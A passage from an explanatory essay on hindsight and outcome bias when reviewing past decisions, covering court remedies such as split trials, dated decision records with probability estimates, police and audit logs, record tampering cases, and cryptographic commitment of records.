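An expert with this much influence could do harm by being wrong. If the true risk had been 20%, a confident witness who said 5% might have excused Russel just as effectively. Kneer and Skoczeń therefore want courts to choose such experts carefully, and suggest that the evidence should match the scientific consensus. The participants heard only one expert, whereas in a real trial the other side would probably call its own expert with a different number. They also read a short story online, without a long file, opposing lawyers or discussion with other jurors. All were in the United States, and Kneer and Skoczeń excluded 29% of the people they recruited for this experiment, for reasons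 such as failing an attention check.

An expert who knows about the flood may also overestimate how likely it was. Oeberst and Goeckenjan therefore suggest blinding the expert where possible. The judge would still know the outcome, but the expert estimating the risk would not.

Records of similar situations can also provide an estimate, such as how often the river has flooded in the past fifty years. Gordon prefers to give this work to a neutral analyst rather than someone immersed in the case, on the theory that more detail makes an outcome seem more inevitable. The analyst still has to decide which years count as similar. Someone who knows about the downpour may be tempted to count only the wet years, so it would be better to choose the years before looking at the results.

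People can sometimes estimate the earlier risk from disguised evidence even when the event is famous. Gordon describes an exercise for trainee intelligence officers in Israel, based on the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. The trainees read reports much like those available before the attack, altered just enough to hide their origin, and estimate how likely war is. Year after year they fail to predict it, although their training covers the lessons of 1973. This evidence is anecdotal, since Gordon heard it from former members of the intelligence corps and gives no figures. But an inquiry could run a similar exercise with outsiders even if all its members knew the outcome.

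### Comparing decisions side by side

Kneer and Skoczeń also had 84 people read both flood endings, presented as the stories of two farmers who had made the same decision. The ending had a smaller effect than when people read only one story (0.49 versus 0.70 for blame, and 0.63 versus 1.18 for punishment). About 80% gave both farmers the same negligence rating, and 90% of those who compared two drivers in the car story did the same for both drivers. In each story, only about half chose the same punishment for both people.

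Kneer and Skoczeń infer that most people who can see both cases consider outcomes relevant to punishment but not to negligence or blame. Participants may also have noticed what the experiment was testing and tried to be consistent. In the bypass replication by Aiyer and colleagues, most people said that outcomes should count towards ratings of a decision's quality, so whether reviewers think outcomes should count may depend on what they have to rate.

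Side-by-side comparison increased outcome bias in another set of experiments, although the researchers had expected it to help. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge someone with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, someone with selfish intentions whose action turned out well, or both together. People who judged both gave more weight to the outcomes, as did people who compared investment managers before recommending how to divide up funds. Those making comparisons overcame the bias when the experimenters emphasised intentions before revealing the outcomes.

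The two studies probably disagree because they compared different things. Russel and Miller differed only in what happened to them, so anyone who graded them differently had to do so because of luck. The people in the experiments by Sezer and colleagues also had different intentions, and results may be easier to compare than motives. Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that evaluators relied more on individual performance, and less on gender stereotypes, when they assessed candidates side by side. Comparison may draw attention to results in general, which helps in choosing staff but not in judging whether a past decision was sound.

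A reviewer should compare the decision with an identical one that ended differently, even if someone has to invent the second ending. Comparing it with another real decision that happened to go well is riskier, and a reviewer who does so should at least read the reasons for both decisions before learning either result.

One of Sezer's co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for Gino's joint papers, her three co-authors on this paper state that she did not collect any of the data for these experiments.

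### Setting the criteria in advance

The outcome can influence reviewers more when the question is vague. "Did Russel check the official flood forecast before cancelling the protection?" is easier to answer consistently than "Did she act reasonably?", provided that somebody chose the first question before the flood. Courts also use more specific questions when they ask whether a defendant followed professional custom or government regulations. According to Gordon, following them usually counts as evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive.

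The evidence that this reduces bias is indirect. Gordon describes a 2011 study by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich in which judges decided whether a police search had been legal. Judges who knew what the search had found overestimated how likely it had been to find anything, but their rulings on its legality were much the same as those of judges who did not know. Gordon suggests that they relied on rules of thumb, such as how much weight to give an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. Judges can develop such rules without hindsight because they also decide on search warrants, before anyone knows what the police will find. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving rules to some judges and not others.

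The Norwegian audit of breech births also suggests that written criteria help limit hindsight bias, since reviewers gave lower ratings to births that ended in death only on the judgment that had no such criteria.

Written criteria, however, often do not fit the case. Gordon notes that comprehensive, up-to-date guidelines exist for only a small minority of medical conditions and rarely match a particular patient exactly. Reviewers then have to interpret them, and knowing the outcome can influence how they do so. Written criteria are also better suited to grading past conduct than to learning from it. An accident may show that a checklist left out something important. The organisation should then change the checklist without blaming the people who followed the old one.

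Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* advises hospitals to have a screener write questions for each case, such as whether the surgeon should have arranged a CT scan before operating. The questions are meant to focus reviewers on the care instead of the result, but it offers no trial evidence for this advice. A question about a missing scan can also reveal where the problem was. A hospital could avoid this by using the same questions for every case of a given type, including those that ended well.

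### Deciding liability before hearing about the harm

Courts can split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant is liable before they hear how badly anyone was hurt. In New York, *Rule 202.42. Bifurcated trials* encourages judges to do this in personal injury cases where it may simplify the issues or help resolve the case fairly and more quickly. Splitting the trial might help because, as Diamond and Salerno explain in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, the severity of an injury should affect only the amount of compensation, but it also influences judgments of negligence.

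In an article for The Jury Expert, the social psychologist Matt Groebe describes a test of split trials in which college students judged a version of the drawbridge case. Of those who acted as town councillors before any flood, 41% voted to require a bridge operator. Of the mock jurors who learned the full extent of the damage to the bakery, 95% found the town liable for not having an operator. In a split trial, where jurors knew that the owner was suing over a flood but not how severe it had been, only 54% found the town liable.

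The three groups in Groebe's experiment gave similar estimates of the probability of a flood, so there was no clear hindsight bias for a split trial to eliminate. Groebe nevertheless concludes that splitting the trial eliminated it, because the figures of 41% and 54% did not differ significantly. The split may instead have reduced outcome bias, by sparing jurors the details that made them want to compensate the owner. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because jurors in the original drawbridge experiment who knew about the damage found the city liable about as often as Groebe's jurors did in a split trial.

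Jurors who do not know how bad the harm was may imagine it. In a second experiment, Groebe had some jurors in a split trial read about a minor flood and describe the most likely damage to the bakery. Others read about a recent disaster in Nashville and described the worst damage they could think of. In the first group, 52% found against the town, compared with 76% in the second. Groebe advises defence lawyers to encourage jurors to expect mild damage, and plaintiffs' lawyers to do the opposite. A judge who splits a trial would therefore need to control what the lawyers suggest about the damage.

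Conklin calls the research on split trials mixed and doubts that they are practical. Jurors can guess that somebody got hurt, and an injured plaintiff may have to testify in a wheelchair during the first stage. Some witnesses have to appear twice, which adds to the cost. According to Oeberst and Goeckenjan, German criminal courts probably cannot split trials this way. Only the responsible judge could lawfully limit the information, and an offence of negligence requires proof that the defendant caused a foreseeable harm.

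Defendants win more often in split trials, and one reader of Groebe's article objected that this could be unfair to plaintiffs. Groebe replied that negligence should depend on conduct, not the size of the injury. That is right if conduct is judged as of the time it occurred, but a lower rate of liability does not show that the verdicts are more accurate. Groebe adds that juries award higher damages in split trials once they have found a defendant liable, so splitting a trial does not always favour the defendant.

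Splitting a trial into stages can also end a case before the harm comes up. Harvard's *The Woburn Story* describes a trial over polluted drinking water in Massachusetts that the court planned in three stages. After the first stage, the jury cleared one company, Beatrice Foods, and allowed the case against another, W.R. Grace, to continue. Grace then settled for $8 million, so the jury never reached the later stages.

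### Legal rules that limit what a court reviews

Some legal rules keep courts from judging the decision itself. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that company directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed to be the company's interest. Unless the person suing can overcome that presumption, the court does not judge whether the decision was good. This should reduce outcome bias, but that is an argument, not an experimental finding. Hindsight can still affect whether the directors seem to have had enough information, since a report they never commissioned may look essential after the company has collapsed.

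Other rules exclude evidence. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence. If Russel built a permanent flood wall after the deaths, her workers could not use it as proof that she should have acted sooner. Diamond and Salerno think concern about hindsight may partly explain the rule, which also avoids discouraging people from making things safer after an accident.

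Such a rule works best if nobody hears the evidence. Diamond and Salerno describe a 1994 experiment by Landsman and Rakos in which judges and jurors read a product liability case. Some also read potentially biasing evidence that the court had ruled inadmissible, and both the judges and the jurors who read it were more likely to find the defendant liable. A review panel that wants to ignore later safety improvements should therefore have someone remove any mention of them from the file.

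Courts could also demand stronger proof. Gordon discusses a proposal to require "clear and convincing" evidence in negligence cases, usually taken to mean about 70% certainty, instead of the usual test of whether the claim is more likely true than not. If hindsight made every case look 20 percentage points stronger than it was, the higher standard would roughly cancel out the bias. But the bias varies from case to case, and Gordon cites some evidence that the standard of proof makes no difference to juries. Israel's Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war in Lebanon, voluntarily adopted a similar policy. It reported that it had avoided passing judgment where the fault was not clear from the facts.

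All these forms of deference can protect poor decisions. Directors who collect extensive advice and then make a foolish choice may escape liability under the business judgment rule. If no farmer along the river paid for flood protection, a court that deferred to custom would excuse them all, however obvious the danger. *Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability* (1999) therefore argues that lawmakers should test more even-handed reforms, such as split trials and allowing jurors to take notes and ask questions, before giving defendants extra protection.

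Defendants also may not need more protection overall. Diamond and Salerno cite a study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims, in which independent medical experts judged whether an error had caused the harm. In 16% of the claims, the experts found an error but the patient received nothing, and in 10% they found no error but the patient received money. On these figures, the system fails patients more often than it fails doctors. But the experts knew about the harm when they looked for errors, so hindsight may have led them to find too many.

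## What does a record made before the outcome add?

A decision record is a dated account of a decision, its reasons and its expected risks, written before anyone knows the outcome. It preserves the decision maker's view at the time, which even the decision maker may later be unable to recall. If nobody wrote down an estimate of the risk of a flood beforehand, an expert who estimates it afterwards has to imagine not knowing that the flood happened.

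### How people misremember their own forecasts

Before each of President Nixon's 1972 trips, to China in February and the Soviet Union in May, Fischhoff and Beyth (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974) had Israeli students estimate the probability of fifteen possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. The students did not expect a second questionnaire. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers asked them to recall their percentages, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

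About three quarters of the students tended to remember their forecasts as higher than they were for events they believed had happened. Only 57% tended to remember them as lower than they were for events they believed had not happened, which is not clearly different from chance. In the trend Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a typical forecast of 50% was remembered as just over 70% if the student believed the event had happened, and just under 40% if the student believed it had not.

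The upward shift was more common after three months or longer (84% of students) than after two weeks (67%). This does not prove that memory gets worse with time, because the students who waited longer came mostly from an introductory course and the others from more advanced ones. Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) point out this problem in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*

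Making a forecast did not seem to protect people from hindsight bias. Another 64 students, who had made no forecasts, tried to say what they would have predicted. Their answers leaned towards what had happened about as often as those of the students who had written down forecasts.

Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) propose in *Hindsight bias: How knowledge and heuristics affect our reconstruction of the past* that when people cannot retrieve an old judgment, they make it again from the clues they have, some of which the outcome has filled in. In their example, a colleague named Peter bet on Al Gore to win the 2000 US election and later remembered having picked George W. Bush. Peter might have known that people found Gore dull but had no opinion of Bush's charisma. After Bush won, Peter would assume that Bush had charisma, so repeating his original reasoning would now lead him to pick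 Bush. If this is right, what people didn't know is especially hard to recover from memory, so a record should state it explicitly.

Writing down reasons for an answer may help people remember it a little better. Hell and colleagues had 59 biology students answer 88 questions, such as the length of a hundred-mark banknote, and give a brief reason for half of their answers. A week later, after seeing the correct answers, the students tried to recall their own. Their recollections had moved towards the correct answers by between 1% and 22% of the distance, depending on the conditions. They moved less when students had given reasons, though this may be only because the students spent longer on those questions.

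In 1987 Davies tested whether writing notes or rereading them reduces hindsight bias. Participants read descriptions of psychology experiments, and half of them wrote down their thoughts, including reasons for possible results. Two weeks later, participants judged how likely the results had seemed beforehand. Hell and colleagues report that those who had written notes showed as much bias as the others. But according to Gordon, people who got their earlier notes back showed less bias when recalling their predictions. These results suggest that an organisation gains little from having people write notes that nobody rereads.

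Correcting people once doesn't teach them to remember their estimates better. Gordon describes two experiments, from 1989 and 1996, in which people learned how far their reconstructions were from the original estimates and then tried to recall new estimates. Their hindsight bias did not shrink. An organisation therefore needs a record of each important decision, even if its staff have already seen how unreliable their memories are.

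### What to write down

Suppose that a hospital is about to replace its paper prescriptions with software. A useful record could fit on one page:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should all 20 wards switch to the new software on 14 March? |
| Options rejected | Switching ward by ward, because staff would have to use two systems for six weeks. Waiting until June, because errors with paper prescriptions would continue. |
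| Known | Staff entered 2,000 adult prescriptions in a trial and found no wrong doses. |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested children's doses, which depend on body weight. |
| Probability of serious harm | 5% that a wrong dose caused by the change does a patient lasting harm by 14 April. 8% over six weeks if the wards switch one at a time. |
| Dissent | The children's pharmacist wants to keep the children's ward on paper until someone has tested it. |
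| Who decided | The medical director, on 3 March at 4.15 pm, after advice from the pharmacy and the software team. |
| What would reopen the decision | Two serious dosing errors on any one day. |

The recorded question shows what the hospital was deciding. Without it, a reviewer might criticise the director for buying the wrong software when someone else had bought it a year earlier. The record should also include the rejected options, because every option carried some risk, and the risks of the rejected ones are easy to forget after an accident.

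A percentage is better than a phrase such as "a small risk", which people can interpret as 1% or 20% once they know the outcome. The forecast also needs to define the harm and set a deadline. Fischhoff and Beyth found that their students often disagreed with one another, and with press reports, about what had happened on Nixon's trips. If a hospital writes only "problems with dosing", its staff may disagree about whether the forecast came true. A decision that could lead to several serious harms needs a separate probability for each, because a single overall figure doesn't show which one people were worried about.

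Recording dissent lets a reviewer distinguish objections raised at the time from those people thought of afterwards. The director should also record a reply to the objection, which the example lacks. The last field creates a second decision to review, which is whether to continue. If pharmacists find two serious errors on 16 March and nobody reconsiders, the director may have been wrong to continue even if starting was right.

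### Reading a 5% estimate after the harm

On 26 March, a child receives ten times the intended dose and suffers lasting harm. Without a record, a reviewer might guess that the risk had looked like 20% or 30%. The record gives the director's estimate of 5%, so the reviewer can ask whether that estimate was reasonable given what the hospital knew and, if so, whether it was reasonable to accept that risk.

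According to the recorded figures, switching everyone at once was safer than switching ward by ward. But the estimate looks weak because the trial covered only adults. The director also rejected a cheap precaution suggested by the pharmacist and gave no reason. A reviewer could fairly criticise the director for this without claiming the accident was likely. The record can therefore count against a decision maker as well as in their favour.

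The reviewer should still be careful, because the two entries about children stand out more now that a child has come to harm. Fischhoff's students similarly found the remark about British officers more relevant after reading about a British victory. If the overdose had happened on an adult ward, the same reviewer might have skimmed both entries. The hospital could check this by giving the record to someone who does not know about the accident.

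The accident is some evidence against the 5% estimate, but it cannot show whether the estimate was right, because harms with a 5% chance happen about once in every twenty such situations. Suppose that, before the switch, a reviewer would have given an 80% chance that the true risk was 5% and a 20% chance that it was 20%. In 1,000 situations like this, about 800 would carry the lower risk and produce 40 harms, and about 200 would carry the higher risk and also produce 40 harms. After one harm, the reviewer's confidence in the 5% figure should therefore fall from 80% to 50%. If the month had passed without harm, it would have risen only to about 83%.

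Testing whether an organisation's estimates are good requires checking many of them together. Estimates are well calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Out of 100 separate decisions with a recorded risk of 5%, about five should end in the harm described. If the estimates were right, the chance of ten or more harms would be only about 3%, so ten harms would be good evidence that people had underestimated the risk.

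Even 100 records are not many for this purpose. If the true risk were 10%, twice the recorded figure, there would be only a 55% chance of seeing ten or more harms. With 20 records, three harms would be weak evidence that the estimates were too low, because three or more would occur about 8% of the time even if every estimate were correct. An organisation can make better use of a small collection by including forecasts of minor problems, which happen more often, and by adding up forecasts with different percentages. Ten risks of 5% and ten of 20%, for example, should produce two or three harms in total. But well-calibrated forecasts of minor problems don't guarantee that the organisation judges the risk of disasters correctly.

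These sums assume that the harms are independent. If one faulty software update causes five accidents, they should not count as five separate errors of judgment. A high forecast may also prompt people to add safeguards that prevent the harm. The record should therefore list the safeguards assumed in the forecast and any added later.

Calibration is also only part of what makes forecasts useful. Suppose that five of 100 decisions lead to harm. Someone who gave every decision a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but would not have helped anyone decide where to take more care. Giving 80 of the decisions a 1% risk and the other 20 a 21% risk also predicts five harms in total, but would be more useful if the harms occurred mostly among those 20.

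Fischhoff and Beyth's results show why this check should not rely on memory. Their students' original forecasts were fairly well calibrated except for unlikely events. The students believed that 16% of the events they had given a 5% chance had happened, and 10% of the events they had given no chance. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had happened. Their errors about unlikely events did not show up in the remembered forecasts, and most safety decisions involve harms that people consider unlikely.

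This can also lead people to prepare badly for the next decision. In an example from Fischhoff and Beyth, someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. That person may resolve to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and so be unprepared again the next time something they gave a 30% chance happens.

### Police logs and audit files

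British detectives who investigate serious crimes have to keep a decision log. Each decision goes on its own page of a numbered book, with the time, the date and the signature of the officer who made it. *Case decision logs*, an archived piece of UK government guidance, calls for a record of every significant decision in a criminal investigation, made "at the time" and with reasons that can withstand later scrutiny.

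*Analysing decision logs to understand decision-making in serious crime investigations* (Dando and Ormerod, 2017) examined 60 decision logs from two police forces. In one case, a man was found dead in a park with head injuries, and the first detective treated the death as murder by a stranger. A pathologist said the injuries were consistent with a fall, but the detective wrote that this opinion was unreliable and should be ignored. A second detective took over and, about 20 hours after the death was reported, listed three explanations, two of which involved a fall. Investigators eventually concluded that the man had died by accident and had not been robbed.

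A reviewer of this case could see that evidence for an accident existed on the first day, and how each detective responded to it, without relying on either detective's memory. But while some officers carefully recorded each possible explanation and piece of evidence, others wrote very little. In the first quarter of their logs, the seven detectives with at least five years' experience of leading investigations recorded an average of 2.84 explanations, compared with 1.38 for the seven with three years or less.

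The less experienced detectives may have thought of fewer explanations, or they may have thought of as many but written fewer down. Dando and Ormerod could not tell which, and a reviewer would have the same difficulty. The format of the logs may be part of the problem, because officers are asked to record the decision first and their reasons second. Dando and Ormerod suggest asking officers to list several explanations before they decide. If an explanation was missing, a reviewer would then have better reason to think the officer had not considered it.

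Keeping a log can also improve the decision itself. In one case, a detective investigating a woman's disappearance wrote down that her husband had phoned two people to ask where she was, and had then told them that she was visiting a friend. The police had already had this information for some time, but writing it down made the contradiction obvious, and they soon declared the husband a suspect. Dando and Ormerod also cite research on British fire and rescue commanders, who thought more about goals and consequences after training in stating their reasoning aloud, and took no longer to decide.

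The rules for financial auditors in the United States are much more detailed. Under *AS 1215*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an experienced auditor with no connection to the work must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. The file must include significant information that contradicts the final conclusions. A team member who disagrees with those conclusions should record the disagreement.

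Auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report, and keep it for seven years. After the deadline they may not delete anything, and any addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If the file does not show that they did the necessary work, a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

The PCAOB cut the time limit for assembling final audit documentation from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that one reason for the change was to leave less time for improper alterations. The 14-day limit first applied to firms that had issued audit reports on more than 100 companies in 2024, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. It applies to all other firms for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB's amended text keeps the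 limit in the version of the standard that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Auditors close their file shortly after reaching their decision, but usually well before anyone discovers that a company's accounts were false. The police log records decisions as they happen, while the audit rules are better at preserving disagreement and contrary evidence. Neither requires a numerical probability, so even a police force or audit firm with perfect files couldn't check its calibration.

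### Research plans written before the results

Scientists have a similar problem when they review one another's work, because an exciting result can make the methods look better. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*. They sent a made-up clinical trial to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. The treatment made a difference in only one of the trial's two versions, but the methods sections were identical.

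| Reviewers' response | Treatment made a difference | Treatment made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average score for methods, out of 10 | 8.24 | 7.53 |
| Average number of deliberate errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Reviewers who read the positive result found about half as many of the errors the researchers had planted as the other group did. This is outcome bias in a professional review, mostly in the form of leniency. Both groups had a full written account of the methods, but the result still influenced their scores.

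Many researchers now preregister their studies by depositing a dated plan before they collect or analyse the data. Readers can then check whether the researchers changed their hypothesis or analysis after seeing the results. Some journals also offer registered reports, where reviewers assess the question and methods before any results exist, and the journal agrees in advance to publish the study if the researchers follow the plan.

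*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports, which reviewers approve before the results are known. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Reviewers cannot reject a registered report for a disappointing result, and researchers have less opportunity to adjust their analysis until they get a positive one.

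The gap does not measure reviewers' bias alone. Researchers chose the format themselves and may have used registered reports for hypotheses they thought less likely to be true. More than half of the registered reports were replications of earlier studies, which often fail. But even among those that were not replications, only half supported the first hypothesis.

### Do records make outside reviewers fairer?

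The experiments by Fischhoff and Beyth, Hell, and Davies concern people's memory of their own judgments. A reviewer usually judges someone else's decision and has no earlier forecast of their own to remember. Hertwig and colleagues treat these as different research designs, and a remedy that works in one may not work in the other. Gordon suggests that Davies's participants may have used their notes only to jog their memories. In 2014 Gordon knew of no test of whether notes also help people judge what others could have predicted.

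Indirect evidence suggests that records made beforehand can reduce the outcome's influence on reviewers. In the strawberry-farm experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń, an expert's estimate of 5% almost eliminated the outcome's effect on how likely people thought a flood had been. A recorded estimate might have a similar effect, with the advantage that nobody could have adjusted it to fit the outcome. But reviewers may, sometimes rightly, trust a decision maker's own figure less than an independent expert's.

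A recorded risk will probably do less to prevent outcome bias, which persisted in the bypass experiment even though everyone knew the risk. A reviewer may accept that the risk of a dosing accident was 5% and still blame the medical director more because a child was harmed.

Long records could make hindsight bias worse. Gordon cites a 1981 study by Pennington in which a longer description of an event produced more bias than a short one. Putting a one-page record like the hospital's at the front of the file may help, because the reviewer would first see which facts the decision maker considered important. This too is untested.

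The dispute over Robert Falcon Scott's expedition to the South Pole shows both the value and the limits of old records. Scott and four companions died on the way back in 1912, and the historian Roland Huntford later criticised their preparations. As Hertwig and colleagues recount, the scientist Susan Solomon compared the weather observations in the expedition's diaries and letters with 17 years of data from Antarctic weather stations. She concluded that the men had met exceptionally rare cold and that their plan would have worked in a normal year. The diaries preserved the temperatures, but Solomon needed the modern data to show how unusual they were. A reviewer with a record of a single decision may similarly need outside data to tell whether the decision maker's expectations were reasonable.

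Records most clearly help outside reviewers by making blinded review possible. Reviewers of a registered report can judge the methods without knowing the result because the researchers have already written the plan. A hospital could do the same by sending its one-page record to outside pharmacists before the switch, or afterwards without mentioning the accident. Without such a record, someone who knows about the accident would have to write the account for the pharmacists, and might give away what happened.

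## How can a decision record mislead, and how can it be made trustworthy?

A decision record shows a reviewer the decision maker's earlier view only if the decision maker wrote it before the outcome, believed what they wrote and left out nothing important. After something goes wrong, people have a motive to change the record to make themselves look better, and many write the original with a future critic in mind.

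### Records changed after the event

The clearest cases come from auditing, because regulators inspect auditors' files and punish tampering. In 2012 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, was about to inspect Deloitte's Brazilian firm, which had audited an airline's 2010 accounts. According to the PCAOB (2016), a partner told junior staff to alter the audit papers to hide faults the firm already knew about, and several partners then gave false testimony. The firm paid $8 million, and one senior manager received credit for reporting that the firm's leaders were obstructing the investigation.

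The dates in a file can also be false. The PCAOB (2025) permanently barred an audit partner from working with the firms it regulates after finding that the partner had created and changed papers months after the files should have closed. Some of the new sign-off dates made it look as if the partner had prepared the papers during the original audits. The partner gave inspectors altered papers from five audits, then gave investigators the same papers and altered papers from three more audits. The partner settled without admitting or denying the findings.

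Software that dates each entry automatically is only as reliable as the clock it uses. Between 2016 and 2018, Deloitte auditors in Ontario reset their computers' clocks and backdated more than 930 papers in at least 39 audits, according to CPA Ontario (2023), the province's accounting regulator. CPAB (2021), Canada's audit regulator, found that this often happened after someone had run a program that checks for missing or inconsistent sign-offs, such as a reviewer approving a paper before its author had signed it. Some auditors used the program's results to make poor records look tidy.

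Hospital systems usually keep an audit trail, an automatic log of who opened or changed each part of a patient's record and when. Ghaith, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, describe a patient with chest pressure whose doctor sent them home with an antibiotic. The patient died the next day of a blood clot in the lung. The audit trail showed that the doctor had added to the record after the death, writing that the patient had refused a heart tracing and that the doctor had examined the patient's calves. Ghaith and colleagues point out that these additions may have been true but looked like a cover-up, and the doctor settled for $3 million.

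An audit trail can also show what somebody read, which matters when a decision is judged by what was known at the time. In a case from Contemporary OB/GYN's *Electronic records and metadata*, a surgeon testified to having fully reviewed all the patient's studies before removing her womb. The audit trail showed that the surgeon did not open them until after the patient sued. A reviewer needs the audit trail as well as the record, and may have to insist on getting it. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes a lawsuit by a patient who needed an amputation after foot surgery, in which the hospital handed over the record but objected to producing the audit trail.

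### Records written to satisfy someone else

A record that nobody has altered can still be untrue. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, sent observers to follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. They typically documented reviewing symptoms in 14 body systems, but audio recordings of the consultations supported only five. The researchers could confirm 38.5% of the documented symptom reviews and 53.2% of the documented physical examinations that an observer could have seen.

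Much of the gap in the symptom reviews came from a stock phrase that all other systems were normal, which the researchers counted as a claim to have reviewed all 14. Without that phrase, they could confirm 54.2%. Berdahl and colleagues point to American rules that tie payment to documentation, and to software that fills in text automatically. The doctors were more accurate about what mattered to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that area, compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose or throat. A reviewer might therefore trust the entries most relevant to the decision more than the routine ones, although nine trainees are too few to establish a general rule.

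Other records exist mainly to protect the people who write them. Ghaith and colleagues describe a patient with a headache who left an emergency department before his tests were complete, after signing a form to accept the risks. He died days later of a burst aneurysm, and the court issued a $9 million verdict. The form did not convince the court that the doctor had explained the danger properly or tried hard enough to make him stay. A safety form that says "risks considered and accepted" would likewise not show a reviewer whether the risks were properly considered, because it gives neither the risks nor the reasons for accepting them.

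### Doubts and conversations missing from the file

Leaving out a doubt is harder to detect than changing a date, because the file contains nothing suspicious. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who deal with the aftermath of cyberattacks. One former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a particular server as vulnerable. A lawyer told them he or she asked investigators to leave recommendations out of reports. If an investigator listed nine improvements and the client made only three, the list could be used against the client after a second attack.

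A colleague's separate notes sometimes preserve what the main record omits. In another case from Ghaith and colleagues, a doctor recorded a normal examination of a man with chest pain who later died of internal bleeding. The nurse who had seen him on arrival had written that he was "cool, moist, and mottled", which are signs of shock. The court accepted the family's argument that the doctor's account was inaccurate. An organisation can create the same protection by letting people who disagree with a decision write their own entries, instead of having the decision maker summarise their objections. The PCAOB's rules for auditors also require the file to explain how the team resolved a disagreement.

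Unrecorded conversations and messages cause similar trouble. A trainee doctor in New York said that a neurologist had advised against more tests for a patient with a headache, who then died of a brain haemorrhage. The neurologist did not remember the conversation, and nobody had recorded it. Ghaith and colleagues report that the jury thought one of the two was lying and awarded the family $44 million. US securities rules require auditors to keep certain emails and other correspondence as well as the formal file. A decision record could link to the messages that changed somebody's mind, briefly summarise any important call and name those who took part.

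### Does the threat of a lawsuit make people write less?

People often say they would write more openly if a court could never read the result. Schwarcz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, from 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers said they always encouraged a final written report on a cyberattack, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator said under 5% of cases had a formal report, because a report would have to document "all the screw ups". Some clients got only a spoken account or a few slides. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs".

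Several lawyers said they had changed their practice after court rulings in 2020 made it less certain that they could keep such reports confidential. One estimated that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the rulings, and that at least 75% now did not. The timing supports the claim that legal disclosure was the cause. But the lawyers were relying on memory, and the interviews cannot show how common the practice is. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention a less flattering explanation, that stressing confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of this work.

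A decision record is written before any harm, unlike a report on an attack, but there is some evidence that lawyers discourage earlier records too. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes a finding from the same interviews that lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities.

The lawyers' choices also make the written reports unrepresentative. Some lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the company had been well protected, and less willing if its security had been very poor. Anyone who judged companies' security from these reports would therefore think it better than it was.

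The law can also lead people to write more. A company's lawyer may see only danger in recording a weakness, but doctors have a legal reason to record their advice. Ghaith and colleagues cite earlier research in which 70% of malpractice claims involving documentation concerned missing documentation. One doctor told a breathless patient to go to the emergency department but did not write it down. The patient went home and died, and the doctor settled for $2 million.

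Electronic logs may also help honest defendants. In *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes*, Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan analysed 13,503 malpractice claims from Florida and found that they ended 8% to 13% sooner when the hospital had used electronic records, perhaps because both sides could see what had happened. They did not test whether the results were fairer. They also mention evidence that some hospitals put off buying information systems because courts could demand the data.

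Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the documents from a cyberattack investigation confidential while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about the attack. A similar rule for decision records might keep frank statements of doubt confidential without hiding the facts behind them. Nobody has shown that such a rule would make people more candid, and too broad a rule would let organisations hide careless decisions.

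### Fixing the text without publishing it

An organisation can prove that it has not changed a record while keeping the contents secret. The method, called a cryptographic commitment, uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short digest. A small change to the file produces a completely different digest. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a digest to an unknown file, or to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest.

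Take the hospital that decided on 3 March to switch to new prescription software, and put the risk of lasting harm at 5%. It could commit to its record in four steps:

1. The hospital saves the final record as a file and has a computer generate a long secret random number.
2. It puts the number in front of the record and calculates the digest of the two together.
3. It publishes the digest that day somewhere it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper notice.
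4. After the child's overdose on 26 March, it gives a reviewer the record and the number. The reviewer repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published digest.

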